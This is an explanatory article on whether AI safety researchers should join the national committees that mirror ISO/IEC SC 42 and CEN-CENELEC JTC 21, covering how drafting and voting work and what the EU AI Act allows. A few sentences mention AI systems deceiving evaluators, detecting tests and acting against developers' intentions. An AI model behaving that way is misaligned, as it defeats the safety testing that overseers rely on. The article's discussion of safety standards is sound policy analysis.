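# AI Safety Researchers on National Standards Committees as a Strategy for Frontier Risk

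## How national committees shape AI standards

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something, such as the size of a shipping container or a laboratory method for measuring lead in food. The regulation that governs the European Union's standards system treats standards as voluntary specifications for products, production processes or services (European Union, 2012). Companies can ignore a standard, but a law, a contract or a large customer may give them good reason to follow it.

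Committees of outside experts write AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) opened a joint AI committee in 2017, and a European one followed in 2021. Both work through national committees, which people with relevant expertise can apply to join. Some researchers who worry about severe risks from AI argue that their colleagues should apply, since a standard can shape what companies do and what regulators check. Others think the committees are too slow, too dependent on consensus or too dominated by companies to be worth the effort.

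The dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Frontier risk is the severe harm to public safety that these systems could cause or make easier. Typical worries are that a system will help someone with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, or that it will act against its developer's intentions and people will fail to stop it.

Much also depends on whether a committee writes a product standard or a process standard. A product standard fixes a result that the product must achieve. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in a guide to standard-setting under the EU's AI Act, give the example of food, where experts set a limit for lead in parts per million and a laboratory checks a sample against it. A process standard specifies steps for an organisation to take, such as assessing risks and recording the reasons for accepting them, without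 fixing the result. Pouget and colleagues doubt that anyone will find numerical limits for the AI systems the Act regulates, because the systems are so varied and nobody has decades of experience with them. They expect standards that rely on expert judgement.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the standards, contains a clear example of a process requirement. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), one measure has providers allocate four responsibilities for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers meet the measure by assigning these duties to the right people, and the measure sets no limit on how dangerous the model can be.

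### The committees and their members

The international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Its programme ranges from basic terms and data to trustworthiness and applications (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). According to ISO, the American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat. The members are countries, each represented by a national standards body such as BSI in the UK or DIN in Germany. Under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), every country has one vote in a joint committee, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Participating members have a duty to vote and contribute. A country may instead choose to be an observing member, which can comment and attend meetings without that duty.

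JTC 21 is SC 42's European counterpart. CEN and CENELEC (which handles electrical matters) set it up in June 2021, and the Danish standards body runs its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards, including those of SC 42, and writes its own where European law or policy needs something else. For example, SC 42 had already produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the AI Act and asked for a new European standard on quality management. JTC 21's membership also reaches beyond the EU. *European AI standardization and the AI Act* (Hilding and Fischer, 2024) lists British experts among the leaders of two of its five working groups.

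Each country's seat is backed by a mirror committee, a national committee that follows an international or European one, decides the country's votes and comments, and nominates its experts. For AI, the British committee is BSI's ART/1, the German one is DIN's NA 043-01-42, and in France the standards body AFNOR runs a commission on artificial intelligence. The American committee, INCITS/AI, mirrors SC 42 and can also develop American national standards; the United States has no seat in JTC 21. One committee can mirror both the international and European committees. Luxembourg's does, and its members get access to the work of both, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the country's standards body, ILNAS.

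These are large groups by the standards of the field. In *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations*, a talk given in September 2025, JTC 21's chair, Hallensleben (2025), said the committee had about 200 direct experts from some 25 countries, with more than 1,000 further experts at national level. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reported around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries at the plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, attended as part of their national delegations. According to a presentation that the Council of the EU published, many of the experts who joined were new to standards drafting, so a safety researcher with no committee experience would not be unusual.

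### Two ways to take part

The gap between 200 and 1,000 reflects two different roles, and people who talk about "joining a standards committee" often run them together.

Members of a mirror committee help decide their country's comments and votes on texts that other people have drafted. The country can comment and vote on every draft. To influence its position, a member has to persuade the rest of the committee, who may work for AI developers, firms that buy AI, ministries, universities or consumer groups. When JTC 21 itself meets, the country normally sends no more than three delegates at a time, and CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires them to convey a national point of view.

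In both JTC 21 and SC 42, national bodies appoint experts to the working groups that draft standards. These experts serve in a personal capacity, so they can propose text without first clearing it with their national body. But the European rules advise them to know their country's position, because a draft that ignores national positions may fail at the vote. Pouget and colleagues add that a code of conduct binds JTC 21 experts to work for the benefit of the European community as a whole, even when that means setting aside the preferences of whoever pays their salary and travel.

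Neither role gives an individual a vote on the standard, because only national bodies vote, according to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*. But one person can hold both roles, so someone who helped write a national comment can then argue for it in the working group that decides what happens to it. Organisations can also obtain liaison status, which lets them send people to working groups without going through a country. SC 42's liaison partners include the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks. Liaison status carries no vote, and CEN-CENELEC tell partner organisations that their members still need to work through the national bodies, where countries' positions and votes are decided.

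### From a comment to a published text

Suppose JTC 21 is drafting a risk management standard, and one clause requires a company to test an AI system before release. A researcher in Berlin wants the clause to require new tests each time the company retrains the system. The clause is invented, but the stages below follow the European rules.

The researcher could have acted before a draft existed, by asking a national body to propose the standard. JTC 21's parent organisations take up a project only if at least five members commit to working on it. In SC 42, the proposer also nominates a project leader and should, if possible, supply a first draft. The proposer has a head start on everyone who comments later, but needs a mirror committee willing to sponsor the idea and other countries willing to provide people to work on it.

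Once a European standards project starts, national bodies must observe a "standstill". They may not publish a national standard that contradicts the planned European one or adds requirements within its scope. A researcher who gives up on JTC 21 therefore cannot turn to DIN for a stricter German standard on the same subject, unless CEN and CENELEC grant an exception.

**Drafting.** A working group now writes the text. One expert, the project editor (some committees prefer "project leader"), edits the draft and proposes how to resolve comments. If DIN has nominated the researcher to this group, this is the easiest time to act. The researcher can propose the sentence on retesting, explain it, hear objections and reword it before any country has taken a position. The group's convenor judges whether the experts have reached consensus and can pass the draft on to the full committee.

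Outsiders cannot easily help at this stage because the European rules discourage sharing working documents beyond the cooperating bodies, and experts may not reveal the contents of unfinished drafts. The EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, criticised this secrecy and raised it with the Commission in November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

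If the researcher belongs only to the German mirror committee, the proposal has to go through that committee, which might adopt the sentence, soften it or drop it. A developer on the committee may object that it retrains its systems every week, while a hospital that buys such systems may want the retesting more than anyone. CEN expects each national body to collect and balance the positions of all interested parties in its country, and to abstain where those parties cannot agree. The researcher therefore has to persuade other Germans first, including some who would bear the cost of retesting.

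At the Enquiry stage, once the chair of JTC 21 finds consensus on a complete draft, all the national bodies receive it for 12 weeks. CEN and CENELEC can add four weeks if a member asks before the period starts. The draft is now public, and anyone with an interest may comment, as Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted* notes. The national bodies collate the comments, and CEN reported that 31 of its national members (91.2%) ran an online platform for this in 2025. A researcher who belongs to no committee can therefore still submit the sentence on retesting, but will not be present when the mirror committee decides whether Germany should adopt it.

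Each country then sends its comments together with a vote: yes, no or abstain. The comments go back to the working group. According to Pouget and colleagues, countries often ask for opposite changes, and the experts must find a compromise or reject a comment and risk a no vote from that country later. They may also remove a passage that has proved too controversial, and the standard then covers less than the Commission asked for. For the sentence on retesting, removal of the passage may be as likely as plain rejection. The committee must decide on every comment. If it holds a meeting to do so, the rules call for it to help those who commented take part, for example online.

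Under CEN's voting guidance, a country that votes yes at the enquiry should approve the final text too, unless the draft has changed substantially or an official assessor has judged it unfit for citation in EU law. A country that votes no can also oppose the final text because the committee rejected its technical comments. If Germany votes yes and attaches the retesting comment, it can rely only on the strength of its argument. If it votes no and gives the missing sentence as its reason, the working group knows that a second no may follow. A researcher who considers the point essential therefore has to persuade the mirror committee both to submit the comment and to vote no, and the no vote will be much harder to win.

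After the enquiry, the national bodies have eight weeks to approve or reject the final text in a formal vote. Technical comments at this stage wait for the next review, which may be up to five years away, apart from rare corrections to prevent a defective standard. The committee can skip this vote if the enquiry result was positive and it accepted no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC went further for some of the delayed AI Act standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures, including direct publication after a positive enquiry vote and a small group of already-active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. For a text under these measures, the enquiry is the last vote, and a newly nominated expert has little chance of joining the final drafting.

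**Publication.** After a European Standard is approved, the national bodies it binds must publish an identical national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting ones. If the sentence on retesting is still in the text, it now appears in the German, French and Danish versions.

SC 42 follows a similar process but adds a committee draft stage before the enquiry. Its members have at least eight weeks to review the draft, and under the ISO/IEC rules this is the main stage for national comments. Committees must respond to every comment. During the enquiry, according to ISO, national bodies circulate the draft widely at home and base the country's vote on the comments they collect.

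### Consensus and the counting of votes

Both systems define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition prevents consensus only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and the process must include an attempt to consider all views and reconcile them. Consensus need not mean unanimity.

In practice, much depends on the committee's leaders. Under the ISO/IEC rules, they decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If one expert objects and no important group shares the objection, they can record it and move on. If the opposition is sustained, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but it is explicitly not a veto. Where consensus remains in doubt, SC 42 can advance a committee draft with the support of two-thirds of the participating members who vote. JTC 21 can decide by a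 majority of its members.

So neither a lone safety researcher nor a lone company can block a text. But several firms with the same commercial worry can more easily pass for "an important part" of the interests concerned than one or two researchers with an unusual worry about frontier risk. The definition helps researchers mainly when other groups, or a few national delegations, share their objection.

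Formal ballots among the national bodies follow fixed arithmetic, and here the two systems diverge.

| | SC 42 (ISO/IEC) | JTC 21 (CEN-CENELEC) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a country's vote | Equal | Partly weighted, in CEN by population |
| Length of the enquiry | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, with a possible 4 more |
| Length of the final vote | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Approval | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | In CEN, 55% of votes in favour, from countries with 65% of the voting countries' population; in CENELEC, a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes |

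A small country's mirror committee offers more voting power per member in SC 42 than in JTC 21, because JTC 21 gives Germany's or France's vote far more weight than Luxembourg's. Neither system counts abstentions.

For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN's *Voting policy* provides for two counts, one of all members and one of "Blue-type" members, broadly the bodies from EU countries and their closest partners in the single market. If the Blue-type members approve a standard, it passes even when the full membership would reject it. If they reject a standard that the full membership approves, the technical boards discuss it, and if there is no agreement, the Blue-type members decide. British experts can still draft and comment on AI Act standards, but Britain's vote on them counts for less than its population would suggest.

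### Harmonised standards and the law

Most standards have no legal force of their own. The main exception in Europe is the harmonised standard, a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of an EU law. For AI, that law is the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, and which will take full effect in 2028 according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat the company as meeting the legal duties the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. The standard remains voluntary, but a company that chooses to show compliance in another way carries the burden of proof.

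The national bodies approve a standard, but the Commission decides whether to cite it. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and flag problems, though they do not draft. After a standard is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and may decline to cite it. In the Berlin researcher's case, the Commission might find the standard too weak without the sentence on retesting, or it might find that the sentence requires more than the law does. Hallensleben listed "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" among the committee's difficulties and named close involvement of the Commission's AI Office as one remedy.

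One AI Act standard has now completed the whole process. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The Commission wanted this standard because ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit, but it is still a process standard. The rest of the Commission's request also concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine, and includes risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. For developers of general-purpose models, the EU has so far relied on the Code of Practice.

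## The case for joining

Advocates of joining do not expect standards alone to make frontier AI safe. Their argument is about who will be present while the committees settle questions that bear on safety. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Committees will write AI standards whether or not safety researchers take part.
2. Regulators, auditors and large customers will rely on those standards.
3. Few of the people in the room know much about frontier risk.
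4. Those who arrive early shape definitions and methods that stay in use for years.
5. So people who understand frontier risk should join now.

SC 42 and JTC 21 have both already published standards, so the work will go on with or without safety researchers. The conclusion also depends on a premise missing from the list, that a researcher who joins can change a text enough to justify the time. Some advocates assume this, but Peter Cihon argued for it at length in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019).

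### Standards as a tool of coordination

Cihon, then a research affiliate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, feared that governments would compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly. Cihon admitted that such races to the bottom seldom happen, because laws and investments change slowly, but thought the stakes in AI might be high enough to cause one anyway. International standards could limit the race by setting a minimum for all countries. ISO and IEC already had members around the world and long experience getting experts to agree, so nobody would have to found a new agency first.

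Standards could also help rivals trust each other. A lab that suspects its competitor of skipping safety tests has a reason to skip them too. If both labs publicly commit to the same standard, each learns something about how the other works without either having to publish technical details that could be misused. Cihon hoped that a modest agreement might lead to a stronger one, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer led to the Montreal Protocol.

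But a commitment that nobody checks gives a rival little assurance. Cihon's report separates standards that companies want to follow from those that must be enforced. A phone maker gains by using the same protocol as everyone else, because its phones can reach more people. A factory that follows a pollution standard pays for the filters while its neighbours get the clean air, so it has a reason to cheat unless an auditor or regulator is watching. Frontier safety looks more like the pollution case, because the developer bears the cost of testing and delay while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Cihon concluded that a safety standard for basic AI research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort from the AI community.

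The report leans on several precedents for what such an effort might achieve:

- ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, had nearly 40,000 certifications in 159 countries in 2017, and the large cloud companies had adopted it or related standards.
- ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in the same year, although certifying one facility could cost more than $100,000.
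- Functional safety standards, which have engineers assess hazards and reduce them to a tolerable level, cover road vehicles and the software in nuclear reactors.

The environmental standard is the most relevant of these because it asks companies to spend money for other people's benefit. Hundreds of thousands of sites adopted it, partly to improve their standing with regulators. But the number of certificates measures adoption, not how much pollution fell, and Cihon conceded that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems. It made the most difference to middling firms that had not previously competed on their environmental record. That is an awkward precedent for frontier AI, where the worry is about a few leading companies, and Cihon has since doubted that standards can easily influence them.

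Functional safety is closer in subject matter. An employee of a self-driving car company told Cihon that every team there cited the relevant standard in its safety strategy. But a car maker applies that standard to a product it intends to sell, and some frontier risks arise while a developer is training or testing a model. Cihon found no precedent for standards that govern fundamental research and thought market forces were too weak to produce them.

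So the report sketched a possible standard. Before starting a project, researchers would fill in a checklist stating exactly what the system should do, what they had done to make it robust, and how they would check its behaviour. Later versions could sort projects by risk, set practices for each level and have outside auditors certify the lab, perhaps by monitoring its use of large amounts of computing hardware. Software could show researchers the checklist before training began. Cihon also wanted a common way to measure what AI systems can do, so that a later safety rule or treaty could refer to it.

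Developers have since written something similar for themselves in frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies that tie dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. A safety researcher who joined a committee today could therefore draw on existing practice, which Cihon's readers in 2019 mostly lacked.

### SC 42, by way of the national committee

In 2019, two international bodies were writing AI standards: SC 42 and the standards arm of IEEE, an engineers' association best known for Wi-Fi. IEEE was further along and much easier to join. A volunteer only had to contact a working group and express interest. IEEE also had projects that sounded closer to the concerns of safety researchers, including one on AI systems that fail safely and another on measuring transparency.

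Cihon still preferred SC 42 because of what happens after a standard is published. Governments cite ISO standards in their regulations, and Cihon could find no similar mandates for IEEE's. ISO had experience with standards that need enforcement, such as its environmental standard, and IEEE had no equivalent. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also tell member countries to use suitable international standards in their technical regulations, and nobody had tested whether IEEE's standards counted. Two limits that Cihon noted weaken the WTO argument. The rules cover only products and their related processes, so they would not support a standard on fundamental research, and countries had successfully resolved few disputes under them.

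Cihon advised researchers to start by joining the national committee that mirrors SC 42, as a step towards a seat in one of its working groups. Cihon thought the best place to begin was the working group on trustworthiness, which was then drafting a report on the robustness of neural networks. In Cihon's view, AI researchers had the technical expertise and money that influence requires, but lacked timely information and knowledge of the institutions. By joining early, they could gain both before more important projects came up.

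Cihon argued that one researcher can matter because standards bodies expect people to give technical reasons for the changes they want, which favours those who know the subject. An expert's testimony to a legislature may have no effect on the law, and a UN expert group can only advise. Experts have real power at a regulator, but they may have to leave research to work there. A committee member can keep a research job and help write the rule.

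This is a good argument for the value of expertise, but others can hire experts too. When Microsoft wanted its Open XML document format to become an ISO standard, it placed employees on several national committees, and they influenced the discussion at ISO. Cihon used this example to encourage researchers, since it shows how much one motivated organisation can achieve through mirror committees. A developer that wanted a weaker safety standard could do the same with a larger staff.

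Cihon also described a way to write most of a standard outside the committees. Bell Labs developed the C programming language and Adobe developed PDF before either became an ISO standard. An approved organisation can submit a finished specification to the joint committee of ISO and IEC, and more than a hundred specifications have become standards this way. Safety researchers could work among themselves until they had a good text, but they would still need allies in the mirror committees because the national bodies would vote on it.

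### What has changed since 2019

Cihon complained that the leading AI organisations were "conspicuously absent" from this work. Only Google and Microsoft of them took part in the American mirror committee, and none took part in the British one. In Europe, Pouget and colleagues now report nearly the opposite criticism, that well-resourced technology companies dominate the process. But committees with many company representatives may still lack people who understand severe risks, since a company can fill its seat with a specialist in compliance or product quality.

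In 2019, SC 42 had only a few preliminary projects, the Partnership on AI was not yet a liaison, and JTC 21, which is directly linked to the AI Act, did not exist. Cihon's test was how a standard takes effect after publication. By that test, a European researcher should now consider JTC 21 at least as seriously as SC 42.

The shortage of frontier expertise is still the premise with the least direct evidence. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022) reported one expert's estimate that the equivalent of about 8 to 15 people worked full-time on technical AI governance focused on very large risks. The estimate covered everything from chip security to forecasting, so only a fraction of those people can have worked on standards. The field has grown since, but JTC 21 has about 200 direct experts, far more than that early estimate, and by default nobody pays them or refunds their travel. Pouget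 and colleagues report common calls for more independent experts and more money to support them. People who study frontier risk are probably a small minority of JTC 21's experts at most.

### From a standard to a legal duty

In August 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has worked at OpenAI, published *How technical safety standards could promote TAI safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about AI risk discuss strategy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. O'Keefe put more weight on standards as a precursor to regulation than Cihon, who had stressed coordination between countries and labs. Once officials decide to regulate, they are likely to draw on methods that experts have already written down and endorsed. If no such methods exist for the most severe risks, officials may regulate without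 them.

O'Keefe listed practices that might be worth standardising and wanted AI safety experts to bring them to existing committees. O'Keefe also acknowledged that researchers' time is valuable, that participants with different incentives may never reach consensus, and that standards governments write into law can cost hundreds of dollars each to read. Seb Krier supported the proposal in a reply but agreed that standards would not solve everything, and wanted someone to study why companies deviate from them. Krier asked what the equivalent of the Volkswagen emissions scandal would be for transformative AI. The question matters for anyone who relies on the second premise, because Volkswagen's cars passed the official tests while exceeding emissions limits on the road.

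*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* raises a related worry, that researchers may discover good safety methods but too few developers may adopt them. People with safety expertise could help by choosing which methods to put in a standard and describing them precisely enough for others to apply, for instance by designing the tests. The piece also suggests that a standards process could let companies agree on guardrails without the antitrust risk they may face if they privately agree to limit how they compete.

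A year later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) set out the steps in more detail. Developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society. The best practices would become national and international standards, which governments could later make compulsory. The paper called for AI safety experts to be involved from the start. The first standards it proposed were assessments of a model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, scrutiny by outside experts, release rules that depend on the assessed risk, and reassessment when important new information appears.

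Anderljung and colleagues called for processes led by experts, with a range of interests taking part and possibly with governments as coordinators. They did not specify national committees, and other institutions could run these processes. They also thought voluntary standards would probably be insufficient for frontier models unless regulators could see what developers were doing and enforce compliance. Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that SC 42 or JTC 21 is the right place for the work.

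The case for joining the committees themselves is strongest in the EU. Brookings' *Small yards, big tents* notes that governments anywhere may turn a voluntary standard into law. The EU, however, planned for standards when it wrote the AI Act. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the Act's safety requirements as high-level outlines that leave significant room for standards to fill in the rest. It warns that without good standards, compliance may become expensive and enforcement inconsistent.

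Article 9 of the Act shows how much is left to standards. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but doesn't say to whom. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard could answer this, say what kind of team should make the judgement, and explain when the company should consult other people. It could also list hazards that a competent practitioner ought to know about. A researcher who studies how AI systems deceive their evaluators could add a hazard that a specialist in hospital software might never think of.

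### Why now

Cihon expected AI standards committees to become more political, and thought researchers should join soon because ground rules would be easier to establish before that happened. He pointed to telecommunications, where governments had come to treat 5G as a contest for national advantage after several generations of mobile phone standards. The United States blocked a foreign takeover of the chipmaker Qualcomm out of concern that China would gain influence over the 5G standard. The comparison is imperfect, since much of the money in 5G comes from patents on technology the standard requires. Cihon granted that the stakes for national industries might be lower in AI, at least in the short term.

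Later texts also build on earlier ones. Once a committee has defined "risk" or "AI system", other working groups tend to reuse the definition, and companies arrange their procedures around it. Anderljung and colleagues likewise thought that timing and path dependency matter greatly in regulating a fast-moving technology. They saw this as a reason to invest early, but also as a reason for caution, because governments that act before they understand the technology may fix immature rules in place.

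A researcher who joins a committee late loses little if its standards are easy to revise, but if they are hard to revise, an early mistake about frontier risk may last as long as an early success. Joining early is therefore most attractive for matters that safety researchers already understand well, such as the need to repeat an assessment after a model changes. It is less attractive for setting a test that next year's models may learn to pass.

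The timing has also changed since Cihon and O'Keefe wrote. JTC 21's first batch of AI Act standards is so far along that a newcomer has a better chance of influencing revisions and later projects. Pouget and colleagues note that the Commission may request standards for other parts of the Act. If it does, experts who already hold seats will be able to help from the first draft.

### When the experts cannot agree

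The argument so far assumes that safety researchers have something to recommend. But nobody yet knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe, and researchers disagree even about what would count as evidence of safety. A committee that runs on consensus seems poorly suited to writing a safety standard under those conditions.

Koen Holtman, who co-wrote the guide by Pouget and colleagues, has answered this objection from inside JTC 21. Holtman is a standards expert at the AI Standards Lab, which drafts contributions on AI risk management, including catastrophic risks (Holtman, 2023, *Open positions*). In an online discussion about safety standards, Holtman argued that disagreement is less of a problem than it appears, because experts can always decline to agree.

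Suppose a company wants to sell a system that ranks emergency calls, and a committee is writing a standard for deciding whether such systems are safe enough. If the committee's experts cannot agree that any verification method works for this kind of system, the published standard will contain no method that the company can use. If the law requires compliance with the standard, the company then cannot sell the system in the EU. If the system is an online service, the company would have to keep EU residents from using it. Holtman thought experts would agree most easily in the worst cases, because when they know a technology to be "radioactively unpredictable", they soon agree that they have no way to verify it.

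If this is right, it would be enough for a safety researcher to keep the committee from endorsing a bad test. The company would then have to find a better one, so the researcher would not need to invent a reliable test for a dangerous system or persuade the company's experts to adopt one.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the argument is wrong if it means an outright ban. Holtman acknowledged this but said the other legal routes would not let a company evade all expert scrutiny. According to the later guide, a company may interpret the Act for itself, with the help of lawyers, books or industry guidance, if it gives up the presumption of conformity. Making its own case could be a serious burden for a small firm but might be routine for a large developer with a legal department. The Commission can also issue "common specifications", official guidance for use until standards are ready,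 so a deadlock among the experts may pass the decision to officials.

The other difficulty is that a working group may drop a controversial passage, as the guide Holtman helped write acknowledges. The effect on safety depends on how the standard is built. If the standard for emergency calls requires a company to use one of the listed verification methods, and the committee strikes a doubtful method from the list, fewer systems can comply, as Holtman predicted. But if the standard tells the company to assess its risks, and the committee strikes a contested clause that would have required a test of how the system behaves in a disaster, the company can comply without running the test.

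Holtman's reasoning applied to standards that define a certain level of safety. The AI Act standards will probably depend more on processes and expert judgement, which makes the less favourable outcome more likely. The Commission can refuse to cite a text with a serious gap, but a company that opposes the disaster test can still use disagreement as effectively as a safety researcher who opposes a weak test.

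A more modest reason to attend still holds. A committee will reject a flawed method only if someone there can see the flaw. A specialist in general software quality might accept a high score on a safety test as good evidence, while a frontier safety researcher would ask whether the model could tell that it was being tested. If nobody asks, the experts may quickly reach consensus on the method, and a company could then use it to show that it has met its legal duty.

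## The case for spending the effort elsewhere

People give two separate reasons for safety researchers not to join standards committees. Some value standards but think formal committees such as SC 42 and JTC 21 should write down settled practice and leave frontier AI to faster institutions. Others think standards work distracts from what would make AI safe, or does harm.

### Settled practice and the frontier

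*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) reports on 50 semi-structured interviews with experts on AI standards. Roberts and Ziosi asked each expert about the current standards, whether these suit advanced AI, and whether formal bodies or other institutions should fill the gaps. They needed insiders because, for many standards, outsiders cannot find out who proposed the text, who drafted it or which companies follow it.

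The interviewees included people who draft standards in formal bodies, members of rival organisations such as business consortia, and government and industry users of the standards. The mix mattered because standards-makers have a stake in the answer. One interviewee said that to some of them, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". An ISO grant supported the research, though ISO might have hoped for fewer doubts about its own role.

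AI standards cover too many subjects for one study, so Roberts and Ziosi examined only those meant to reduce harmful bias in large language models. They chose fairness because it is a complex but relatively mature policy subject. Researchers know several ways to correct bias in a system that does one job, such as shortlisting job applicants. A fair result is much harder to define, let alone test for, in a language model, because it produces text for many purposes, its developer updates it often, and other companies build products on top of it.

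Most interviewees thought international standards could help, but they described four problems.

- **Adoption.** As Cihon had warned of safety standards, companies have little reason of their own to comply. AI developers have customers in every sector, so few buyers are powerful enough to insist. A certificate may also lose its value soon after an auditor issues it, because the model has changed.
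- **Values.** Committees expect members to argue on technical grounds, but fairness is partly a moral question and the law differs between countries. American practice treats it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said it would be illegal in the UK to deploy a standard based on that rule.
- **Participation.** Civil society, small firms and poorer countries had too few people in the process, while some large technology companies had a great deal of influence.
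- **Speed and complexity.** Formal procedures lag behind the technology. Attempts to include more people had slowed them further, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

One response Roberts and Ziosi considered was for new organisations to replace the formal bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO's attempts had little success. But internet companies needed common standards for their products to work together, and AI developers have no such need for a safety standard. Another was for the formal bodies to use their fast-track procedures more. That would weaken the careful consensus that gives their texts authority, and they would still be slower than a consortium or a government institute.

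So they recommended that formal bodies handle "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, mainly through standards for processes and management. Business consortia and government institutes would handle "leading-edge" problems and write detailed technical specifications, such as how to run a particular test. The formal standard would set out the evaluation process, and a company could use a benchmark from a group like MLCommons for one of the steps.

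For the Berlin researcher's sentence on retesting, this would mean that the standard requires testing again after retraining, while a separate document, which specialists could revise every few months, specifies the test. If the standard names one version of the test, it will become outdated along with that version, but if it accepts whichever version is current, the group that maintains the test can tighten or loosen the requirement without any country voting on it.

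### From fairness to catastrophe

Roberts and Ziosi did not design their case to represent every problem in advanced AI, and people probably disagree less over values when the issue is catastrophic risk than when it is fairness. No delegate will defend a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and national laws do not conflict about this as they do about hiring. People still disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who may accept it on everyone else's behalf.

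The technical knowledge is weaker, though. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed US federal framework for frontier AI, noted that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, self-improving AI, cyber capabilities, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Fairness had accepted techniques before language models complicated it. If fairness is now too unsettled for the formal bodies, a test for loss of control is an even worse candidate for standardization.

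The problems with participation and procedure come from the institutions, so they would probably affect a standard on any subject. Adoption depends more on the law behind the standard. Interviews can only show that insiders see these problems, not how much safer or less safe a given standard made anyone.

The fairness case is therefore a reasonable argument for keeping test methods for severe risks out of formal standards for now. It is a much weaker argument for avoiding the committees altogether, because Roberts and Ziosi want the committees to work on process requirements.

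### Safety institutes as the source of expertise

AI safety institutes, some of which now call themselves security institutes, are government bodies that test advanced AI and research its risks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed that they bring frontier expertise into standard-setting, which would reduce the burden on volunteers. It also compared three groups of countries that might write standards together. The institutes have technical staff and international contacts, and can gather views at home on behalf of the public.

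| | Seoul Declaration signatories | United States and China | Members of SC 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Ten countries and the EU, all reasonably aligned politically | The two countries, perhaps with the other signatories | 39 participating countries in August 2024 |
| Responsiveness | High | Medium | Low |
| Legitimacy | Low | Medium | High |
| Expertise | High | High | Low |
| Suitable work | Safety thresholds for frontier models | Plans for responding to incidents | Shared terms and interfaces |

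The ratings, which are the authors' judgements rather than measurements, show a trade-off between speed and recognition. A small group of similar countries can move quickly and revise its texts often, but outsiders, especially China, may refuse to recognise the result. SC 42 has wider recognition but moves more slowly.

Only the SC 42 option works through the national committees. An institute would advise its country's standards body and try to have one of its staff nominated to a working group. The proposal rated this option the easiest to arrange because the committee already exists. The other two would need political backing, and most institutes, including the UK's, would first need a wider mandate. The options can also be combined, since a smaller group could write a standard and then submit it to SC 42.

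SC 42's low score for expertise could be a reason to work elsewhere or a reason to send better-informed people. The proposal took the second view, and argued that institute staff could also guard against industry capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to govern them. Its choice of subjects was less careful. One of its examples for SC 42 was shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work on the inside, even though it also reported that NIST, the US standards agency, had listed interpretability among the subjects that need more basic science before they are ready for standards.

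In 2024 the institutes had done little on standards, and progress since then looks modest. Roberts and Ziosi found in 2025 that the institutes appeared to have weak ties to the formal standards bodies. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is better placed than most because it sits inside NIST, which leads and takes part in international standards work. NIST has also been piloting "zero drafts", preliminary texts written with wide outside input that can give a committee a head start.

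It is less certain that CAISI can supply the missing test methods. Under the framework reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology, CAISI would develop them later, working with the firms it is supposed to measure. A researcher who can design such tests might do more for a future standard by working on them at an institute than by joining a committee that is waiting for them.

### The leading developers and a body of their own

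In a 2022 comment, Cihon suggested that standards are better at spreading good practice through an industry than at changing what the leading developers do. A company new to AI safety can learn a lot from a written procedure, but the laboratory that invented it learns little. This is a serious limitation if the worst risks come first from a handful of companies. The limitation matters less over time, because capabilities also spread, and a precaution that only the leaders take will not help when another company trains an equally dangerous model.

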